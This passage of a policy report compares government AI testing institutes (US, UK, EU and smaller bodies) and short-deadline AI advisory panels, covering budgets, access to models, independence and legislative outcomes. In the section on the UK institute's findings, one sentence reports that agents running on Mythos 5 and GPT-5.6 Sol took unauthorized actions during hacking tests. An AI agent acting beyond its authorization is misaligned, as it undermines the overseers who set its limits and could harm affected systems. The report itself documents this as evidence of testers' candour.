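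Transformer's sources said in July that the center's evaluations and research continued as before, so the order mainly cut off outside readers. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in late July, perhaps because of the British partner or because officials were happy to publicize the weaknesses of another Chinese model. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described publication as halted.

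Nobody outside the government can check the accuracy, coverage or candour of an unpublished report. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as instructions for a working cyberattack. But the center could remove such details and still publish a model's overall scores and the weaknesses of its safeguards, as it did for Kimi K3. The ban also seems inconsistent with NIST's budget targets, because the administration had asked Congress for money to double the number of published evaluations a few months before it stopped publishing them.

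### A small part in the biggest decisions

By July 2026 the administration had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. A government might build a testing center for decisions like these, but Transformer reports that the US center was only peripherally involved in either.

In the Anthropic case, the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on the model's technical abilities. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who gave input on the White House's first response to Mythos. They included Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nobody from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department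 to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

The companies' documents for GPT 5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities but credit the American center with none. This is another sign of the center's limited influence, but not a strong one, because the center may have found problems that the companies or the government chose not to disclose.

### Money, authority or independence?

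Lack of money is the explanation with the broadest support. Kratsios, Obernolte, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI all want the center to have a larger budget, and OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give it more backing. The 9/11 Commission's most effective allies were the victims' families, who wanted the truth whatever it was. OpenAI is a more awkward ally because it would be watching for results about its own products, although a company with bad intentions would be unlikely to ask for a stronger tester.

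More money would probably let the center test more models, and test them more thoroughly, but it would not have kept Burns in the job or the reports public. The administration removed Burns and took the reports out of public view while asking Congress to more than double the center's funds. The same request proposed cutting NIST by more than a quarter, excluding projects chosen by individual lawmakers. The center's increase was the only program increase in the agency, so the administration was evidently not trying to starve it of funds.

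Transformer puts more weight on the center's lack of authority, because no federal official or AI company is legally required to act on its findings. H.R. 9363 would make the center harder to abolish but would change little about its work. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move the center out of NIST, require frontier developers to hire private auditors, and have the center license those auditors. Developers could still ignore the auditors' advice. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying whether the government needs further powers, including subpoenas and guaranteed access to models.

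The department that houses the center had enough legal power to restrict Anthropic's models, so legal power can't be the whole answer. Officials did not have to consult the center's tests before using that power, but a law could require them to. Britain's institute also lacks regulatory powers but appears to have more influence across its government, so a testing office can matter without such powers if ministers and officials want its advice.

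The center's lack of independence best explains what went wrong in 2026. Within a few months, the White House removed a director and the administration stopped the center's reports, and no law prevented either action. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but such evidence would be hard to find because the reports are unpublished.

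Supporters of the new arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information, in a story relayed by Reuters, that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the center's leadership closer to where AI decisions are made. The Mythos case supports this argument, since the center had the technical knowledge but was far from the people making the decisions. The argument also fits Tama's finding that commissions created by the executive branch had more impact than those created by Congress.

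The Federation of American Scientists also wanted the center to have direct access to the White House. Under its plan, the center's director would by law be the chief adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could send warnings directly to them. This would give the director a right to be heard, whereas an informal reporting line lets the White House influence the center without obliging anyone to listen to it. Congress's audit office would review the center after three years.

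In September Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The center is an obvious choice to check whether they are doing so, but two months later the administration had not said how it would check.

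## Do better-funded AI safety institutes in other countries achieve more?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The two institutes do similar work and have tested several models together, and neither can order a company to hand over a model. But Britain spends several times as much on its institute. Comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on how funding affects a review body, although two institutes are a very small sample and they differ in much more than their budgets.

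Britain's institute had a head start over the American center, which began as a new office inside a standards agency. The idea came from a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were growing quickly. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government also set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI that year, which became the institute.

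### Six times the budget, or eight?

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Transformer says this is almost six times the American center's funding, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News says it is about eight times. The two estimates differ mostly because of the center's two-year, $10 million loan.

Transformer adds half the loan to the center's yearly $10 million from Congress, for a total of $15 million. The Associated Press leaves the loan out. £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. Transformer's ratio is right if one counts the loan. The Associated Press's ratio is slightly below 8.9, perhaps because it started from a different British figure.

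Neither ratio includes computing power. UK AISI has priority access to public computing projects worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares those machines with other researchers, so the value to the institute is hard to estimate, but including it would probably widen the gap.

The funding gap is much narrower per employee. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the center, so it spends less than twice as much per employee. Some of the extra money probably goes to outside researchers, since the institute offers more than £15 million in grants.

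In October the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for Britain's institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's yearly funding to about £106 million. The additional £120 million is sixteen times what Congress gives the American center in a year.

### What the British money pays for

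UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays lower salaries than private companies do.

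The American center has the same problem with pay, so pay is a poor explanation for the difference between them. A researcher choosing between the two might care more about computing power, early access to models and whether the job will last. The center lost two directors in 2026, which probably made its jobs seem less secure.

The larger budget also lets UK AISI study more subjects. The American center concentrates on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons. UK AISI works on those too, but it also studies whether models behave as their developers intend, how people could control a model that does not, and how AI could influence people's views. An office with $10 million would have trouble justifying two of its projects. One is a study of how chatbots persuade people, which *Science* published and UK AISI lists among its main work. The other is RealityTest, released in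 June 2026, which tests in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

Some of the British money has helped the Americans. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including in the United States. The two governments also have an agreement to share research and testing. This complicates the comparison, because the center's $10 million would presumably buy less without British help.

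### What each institute has found

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a written answer by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Next Web reports that the American center has completed more than 40 evaluations since 2024. The less-funded American center looks at least as productive by these numbers, but one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and a center can evaluate the same model several times. Neither number measures how thorough the tests were.

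The institutes differ more clearly in how much of their work outsiders can read. The American center has published evaluations of individual models, but it largely stopped in June 2026. UK AISI has published results that track the whole field over several years. It reports, for instance, that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by late 2025. To produce a trend like this, an institute needs steady money to keep testing new models as they appear, and permission to publish the results.

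Companies publish system cards describing a new model's abilities, risks and testing. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit only one of the two institutes, the British one, with finding vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say Britain's pre-release tests have found dozens in total.

The American record was better a year earlier. In 2025 OpenAI credited the center with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. It credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes similar voluntary work by Anthropic with both institutes. Congress gave the center the same $10 million in 2025 as in 2026, so a small budget can't fully explain why the center is missing from the later cards. The counts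 are a rough measure because they depend on which safeguards a company asks each institute to attack and what the company discloses.

UK AISI has also published bad news about its own work, which is a good sign of candour. During its hacking tests, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions. The institute found no real-world harm, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If something similar happened in the American center's tests after June, the public would probably not know.

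### Who listens to the testers?

British ministers use the institute's results. In April 2026, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming capable of hacking work that once required rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin notes that they cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. In September, Narayan (2026) used another of the institute's figures in *Artificial intelligence update*, telling Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

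The institute's staff have unusually direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its directors can put their case to him directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in late November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The American center, by contrast, had only a marginal role in the White House's decisions about Mythos.

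But the two governments were making different decisions. British ministers were choosing what to tell businesses, and a warning is fairly easy to issue. American officials were deciding whether to restrict a leading company's products, which carried much higher financial and political stakes. Britain has no equivalent power over frontier models, so nobody knows whether its ministers would listen to their testers as closely if they had to decide on restrictions.

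Political support has been steadier in Britain. A Conservative government founded the institute, and two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have continued to back it. Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But Labour changed the institute's name and emphasis in 2025. This "reset", as the UK government called it, added a team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security community.

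Those security links seem to have helped. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on defending its computers. Security agencies made the British testers better connected, but in the United States the NSA and others took over some of the work that would naturally have been the center's, measuring how well models can hack. The disadvantage in both countries is that more of the results may stay secret.

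UK AISI's closeness to ministers hasn't made it quick to answer Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to its director that a House of Commons committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date when members would be away.

### How Britain lost early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, though American organizations did get access. The Financial Times reported that no company had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim depends on which models count as major. Members of Parliament were already worried in 2024 that the institute could not get some models before release, despite companies' promises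 at the Bletchley Park summit, Computer Weekly reported.

At first this looked like Anthropic's own choice, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described it that way. Around the same time, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

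The request should not have been a complete surprise. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, an American executive order in June had already proposed a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner saw a model.

Britain regained access in October, after Narayan lobbied for it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, apparently counting from the Politico report. Access returned about 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

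So a government can lose voluntary access however well it funds its testers. Bloomberg described UK AISI as the best-funded government body regularly testing frontier models, but the institute had to wait for another government to change its position, even though nobody involved had publicly criticized its work. The institute's expertise may have helped Narayan's case, because a company that denies the institute access also loses a skilled tester that costs it little, but there is no public evidence either way.

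Britain's dependence on the same companies is growing. The October spending package included a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, supported by up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with the companies UK AISI tests, although the institute itself will not rely on them to operate.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research on verification, where they think a country other than the two AI superpowers could act as an honest broker. Both ideas would give the institute useful work if it lost early access again, but neither would let it warn a company about a dangerous model before release.

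A law could make access to models less dependent on goodwill. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government promised in an earlier response to Parliament to put the institute on a statutory footing, although the stated aim was to strengthen voluntary cooperation. In August 2026 Narayan was still defending the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. Three months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over access to models as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach.

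The same committee admits that most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could still launch in the United States first, and British testers would see the model only after people there were using it.

### What legal powers add in the European Union

The European Union has given its regulator legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Office, which opened in 2024 inside the European Commission, oversees the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No British or American testing institute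 has comparable powers.

These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge. One early comparison favors the British approach. UK AISI, helped by Britain's good relationship with Anthropic, had tested Mythos by mid-April 2026, when ministers cited the results in their letter to businesses. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 only in September, after a process that had begun in the spring, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and for most of that time the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on models, so this is weak evidence of how the two approaches would compare now.

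The AI Act is also limited to models that companies put on the European market, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organizations. The AI Office therefore probably had no more right to test it than UK AISI did. Regulators have the most legal power over companies that want European customers, but that power is weakest before release, when a warning would be most useful.

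### The smaller institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help. The table compares the best-known ones with the British, American and European offices. "None" in the powers column means the institute cannot compel a developer to cooperate. A dash means the table gives no figure or publication, not that the institute keeps it secret.

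| Body | Start | Money | Staff | Powers over developers | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced | Over 100 technical staff | None | Trend reports, research papers, free testing software |
| CAISSI (US) | November 2023 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Less than a third of UK AISI's | None | Model evaluations, largely halted in June 2026 |
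| EU AI Office | 2024 | – | Over 125 in 2025, not all working on model safety | Documents, evaluations, fines, withdrawal from the market | Code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Japan | February 2024 | – | – | None | Guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming |
| Singapore | 2024 | – | – | None | Joint tests with other institutes |
| South Korea | November 2024 | – | – | None | – |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | – | None | Research through partner institutes |
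| India | Announced January 2025 | – | – | None | – |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | – | None | – |

The table can't show whether money improves results across countries, because the institutes opened at different times and several were set up to coordinate research or write guidance rather than to test frontier models. Canada's C$10 million a year is worth less than the American center's $10 million, but much of the Canadian institute's work happens at other organizations. Its research program is at CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, and Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, is one of the partners. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes 2025 at Amii as a year of building its team, capacity and partnerships, so it is too early to judge Canada's findings.

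A small institute can also draw on a larger one's work. Britain deepened its partnership with the Australian institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany a month later. For a country with a few million to spend, learning to use Britain's free software and joining shared tests may be a better investment than building a complete testing team. But the smaller institutes would then depend on Britain's access, which itself depends on Washington.

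### What money can and can't buy

Comparing each institute with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing Britain with America. In both countries, the sudden changes came from political decisions. The American center stopped publishing while its funding from Congress was unchanged, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. UK AISI's budget did not fall in September 2026 either, when the institute was shut out of Mythos 5.1.

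Money matters more to the ordinary work between such decisions. It probably explains much of why UK AISI can follow many kinds of risk at once, build tools that other testers use, and pay outside researchers.

An office with legal authority to demand a model still needs skilled testers, enough computing power to test it properly, and secure storage. If officials don't know what to ask for, a company could comply with every request and reveal little. Voluntary cooperation can reveal more while it lasts, because developers sometimes give trusted testers help that would be hard to specify in a law.

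Neither a large budget nor guaranteed access determines what happens when testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in that case. In Britain, the company can release the model anyway. The US government can restrict a model without consulting its testers. The European Commission can test a model and order it off the market, though it has had those powers for only four months.

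## What have legislative and advisory AI panels produced on short deadlines?

Many government panels on AI, other than the testing institutes, have had much less time to report than the 9/11 Commission's original eighteen months. Canada gave one panel thirty days. None of the panels in the table had its own subpoena power, and for information about companies they relied on published evidence and what witnesses chose to tell them.

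| Panel | Created by | Members | Time to report | Money and staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) | Congress, August 2018 | 15 | 31 months | Up to $10 million in its first year, with its own staff | Congress acted on some advice before the final report |
| Bipartisan House Task Force on AI | House leaders of both parties, February 2024 | 24 lawmakers | 10 months | – | A draft bill by its chair in June 2026, not enacted |
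| California working group on frontier models | Governor Gavin Newsom, September 2024 | 3 leaders, with other researchers | 9 months | – | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
| Colorado AI Impact Task Force | State legislature, 2024 | 26 | 5 months from first meeting | Legislative staff | A bill to repair the state's AI law failed |
| Canada's AI Strategy Task Force | AI minister, September 2025 | More than two dozen | 30 days | – | Government missed its target date for a strategy |
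| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, August 2025 | 40 experts | 5 months for the first report, then yearly | – | First report due July 2026 |
| House Democrats' AI commission | House Democratic leader, December 2025 | 3 co-chairs and 2 ex officio | All of 2026 | – | Opposed a bipartisan draft bill |
| President's science advisers, on AI risk | White House task force, October 2026 | – | The task force itself has 120 days | – | Report pending |

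A dash means that the table gives no figure, not that the panel had no money or members.

### Thirty-one months for the national security commission

Congress created NSCAI a year after China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. Other members worked for Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These members knew the technology well, but their employers could expect to win contracts if the government bought more AI.

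The commission met largely in private at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings to the public.

NSCAI had more time than any other panel in the table, but it still sent Congress several batches of recommendations during 2020, in time for the annual defense bill. One recommendation was to create a National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for academics who cannot afford their own. Congress ordered a plan for it in the defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the commission's final report. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in 2024.

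In its final report of more than 700 pages, NSCAI warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It urged Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. All three governments had announced such restrictions by 2023. NSCAI was not solely responsible, because American officials were already pressing the Dutch about the machines before the report came out.

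The commission's advice on chips has aged well. But the report came out almost 21 months before ChatGPT, so it is little help with the questions about frontier models that later panels had to answer. More time would have fixed this only if the commission had kept working until late 2022.

### The House task force

By early 2024, ChatGPT had made AI a major topic across congressional committees. Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries each appointed twelve members to a bipartisan House task force on AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair.

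The House AI task force's December 2024 report followed almost a year of consultation with business leaders, officials, academics and lawyers. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) notes that the report makes 89 recommendations across 15 chapters, or about six per chapter. The members knew they had covered many subjects at the expense of depth, and Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* quotes their admission that "many issues of significant relevance to AI were not fully explored".

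The timing was a bigger problem than the length. The task force reported on December 17, and the Congress that commissioned the work ended on January 3. Any bill based on the report had to start again in a new Congress, under a new president. By late February, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), members had introduced few AI bills and had not yet reintroduced the main ones to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis.

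The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 seems to be better evidence of uptake, though it doesn't prove that the task force influenced the plan. At a hearing recorded in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, one lawmaker said the plan shared many of the task force's tenets, including support for the research resource that NSCAI had proposed and a role for the US testing center in evaluating frontier models. But the plan also drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and the research resource had been government policy for years.

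Obernolte's later work has a clearer connection. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it would give the testing center a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also require large developers to plan for a new model's risks before releasing it and to report serious safety incidents, and it would bar states from regulating AI development for three years.

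Three months later, no AI safety bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson, who had helped set up the task force, said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". A longer study in 2024 would probably not have changed either man's mind.

### The Democrats start their own commission

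Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025. He said Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force, according to MLex's *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'* (2025). Lieu became one of three co-chairs, with Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

The commission does not claim to be neutral, and its first task is to craft the Democratic Party's AI agenda, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its other tasks include educating Democratic members and holding briefings with industry, academics and civil society. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) quotes Gottheimer describing the job as putting together "the Democratic perspective on AI".

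The House Democratic Commission on AI had a year, with meetings promised throughout 2026 (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). Its most visible result so far is its opposition to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which its co-chairs said "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Lieu was rejecting the work of Obernolte, with whom he had led the bipartisan task force eighteen months earlier. The party hasn't settled on a position. In September, Roll Call reported, Jeffries pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing about AI.

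Unlike the 9/11 Commission's change of leaders, this substitution made the work more partisan, and the two people who once had to agree on a text no longer had to.

### From a veto to a law in California

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He wanted rules based on evidence and announced that three experts would help the state develop them.

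They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Tama's research on security commissions suggests that a panel can succeed even if it was created to make an issue go away. That may well be the motive when a governor vetoes a popular bill and then refers the subject to a panel that includes one of the bill's critics.

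The working group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments for about three weeks, and finished on June 17. It had no access to companies' secrets and didn't try to investigate any of them. It relied on published research and on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies, for example, had known much more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public, and the group argued that governments should not depend on AI developers to volunteer what they know about the dangers of AI.

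The group declined to support or oppose any particular bill. Its recommendations were mostly about getting information out of companies: publishing more about safety practices, protecting employees who report dangers, letting outsiders assess models, and reporting incidents to the government. It also thought training cost alone should not determine which models a rule covers.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the group's final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

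The sequence makes the report look decisive, but comparing the three texts gives a more modest picture.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plans | Required | Favored more disclosure | Required, and public |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Yes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
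| Outside checks on safety | Yearly audits | Outside assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No recommendation | Not required |

Most of what made it into SB 53 had already been in the bill that Newsom vetoed. The law left out the group's most distinctive proposal, legal protection for outside researchers who test a model in good faith. An intermediate version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

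The report probably mattered most to Governor Newsom. He had chosen the group that wrote it and asked for its advice, which made it awkward to reject a bill that followed most of that advice. SB 53's opening findings cite the group by name. Wiener had also helped the bill's chances by dropping the parts of SB 1047 that companies hated most, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill a few weeks before the signing. Without the report, a similar law might still have passed, but Newsom would have had to explain why he had changed his mind.

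The group's haste does not seem to have made its work less accurate, partly because it published a draft in March and then updated its account of the risks in the final version. Developers released more capable models that spring, and the group wrote that evidence of AI helping novices with biological and chemical weapons had grown since the draft.

### Colorado's deadlock

Colorado already had an AI law, SB 24-205, when its task force began. The state passed it in May 2024, becoming the first to pass such a sweeping AI statute, according to the Common Sense Institute (2025). The law requires companies that develop or use AI that helps make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

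Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed Colorado's AI law on May 17. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges* reports that he asked legislators to improve it before its February 2026 effective date, starting with its definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decisions". The Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave the job to a new task force, which it created by converting an old one on facial recognition.

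The new task force first met on August 29, 104 days after Polis signed the law. It had to report by the beginning of February, so two-fifths of its time had already passed. The 9/11 Commission had used less than a quarter of its original term when it held its first hearing.

Robert Rodriguez chaired the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and Brianna Titone was vice-chair. Both had sponsored the law it was reviewing. The other members included business and consumer advocates. According to its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), the task force met six times. In October alone, it heard from public-interest groups and from ten companies, investors and trade groups, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Some of its own members also appeared as witnesses. It set aside only the last meeting, on January 31, for discussing recommendations, and the report was due the next day.

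By then the members had split into an industry bloc and a public-interest bloc. They "found little to agree on", according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. The five-page report sorts the proposed changes by how close the two sides were:

| Degree of agreement | Examples given | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | 0 | – |
| Achievable with more time | 4 | What counts as a "consequential decision" |
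| Possible as part of a wider bargain | 4 | What counts as "algorithmic discrimination" |
| Firm disagreement | 7 | Whether companies should have a "duty of care" at all |

The report doesn't list the agreed changes and describes them only as a handful of "relatively minor" ones. They included neither of the two definitions Polis had singled out. The members wrote that they could make no substantive recommendations on the issues in the last row, and they asked everyone to keep talking.

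The task force's sorting of its fifteen examples gives an unusually direct estimate of how much the short deadline mattered. It judged that more time could settle four of them. Another four needed each side to give something up elsewhere in the law. The remaining seven were disputes about how much protection people should have and who should pay for it. In one, members disagreed about whether businesses with fewer than 50 employees should keep their exemption from some of the rules. Six more meetings might have produced better wording for a compromise on these disputes, but only if both sides had wanted one.

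Later events support the gloomier reading. Legislators had about three months of their session left when the report arrived. A bill to fix the law, SB 318, failed that spring. In August 2025 Polis called legislators back for a special session, where they again failed to agree on the substance and postponed the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026. The task force had listed the law's timing among its firm disagreements, but legislators changed it because a delay was the only measure they could pass.

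The Colorado panel's report was candid about disagreements but less successful at getting its recommendations adopted. Its members told legislators exactly where the two sides differed, rather than trying to look successful with vague recommendations that both would sign, which would have left legislators to discover the dispute later. But they did not record who held which view, beyond saying that industry and public-interest groups often disagreed.

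The two panels had different jobs, so California's success and Colorado's failure don't show that experts do better than interest groups. California's panel wrote general principles that the governor could ignore, and it left the bargaining to Wiener. Colorado's tried to rewrite the clauses of an existing law, with the participation of people who would have to obey it. Experts could have finished Colorado's report on time too, but the industry and consumer groups would then have had the same fight in the legislature.

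### Thirty days in Canada, five months at the UN

In late September 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a task force to help write a new national AI strategy and gave it the month of October, which he called a "sprint". The members, mostly from companies and universities, each consulted their own contacts. They submitted separate papers on subjects such as research, skills and safety, and did not have to agree on a joint report. More than 11,000 people and organizations also answered a public consultation that month. Civil society groups protested that a month was far too short to consult people properly.

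The government had planned to publish its strategy by the end of 2025, but publication slipped into 2026. The sprint therefore added more time than it saved. Officials had to read and reconcile the papers afterward, work that a panel with another two or three months could have done itself.

The United Nations took longer to choose its panel's members. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members then had about five months to prepare a first report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. Their mandate is to summarize evidence without prescribing policy. This should make agreement easier, but nobody can judge the panel by how many of its recommendations governments adopt. Members serve three-year terms and report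 every year, so they can fix omissions in the next report.

### The White House's 120 days

The newest American effort has one of the shortest deadlines. On October 4, 2026, Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. They include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its leaders have plenty. The FTC can demand documents from companies, so the task force may have better access than its legal status suggests.

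The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). That period began when it adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, and ends on about February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas for the advisers to cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Presumably the advisers will have to finish well before February if the task force is going to use their work.

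In theory, this division of labor is sensible because the subject is narrower than what the House task force covered in fifteen chapters, and the report will go to people who can act on it.

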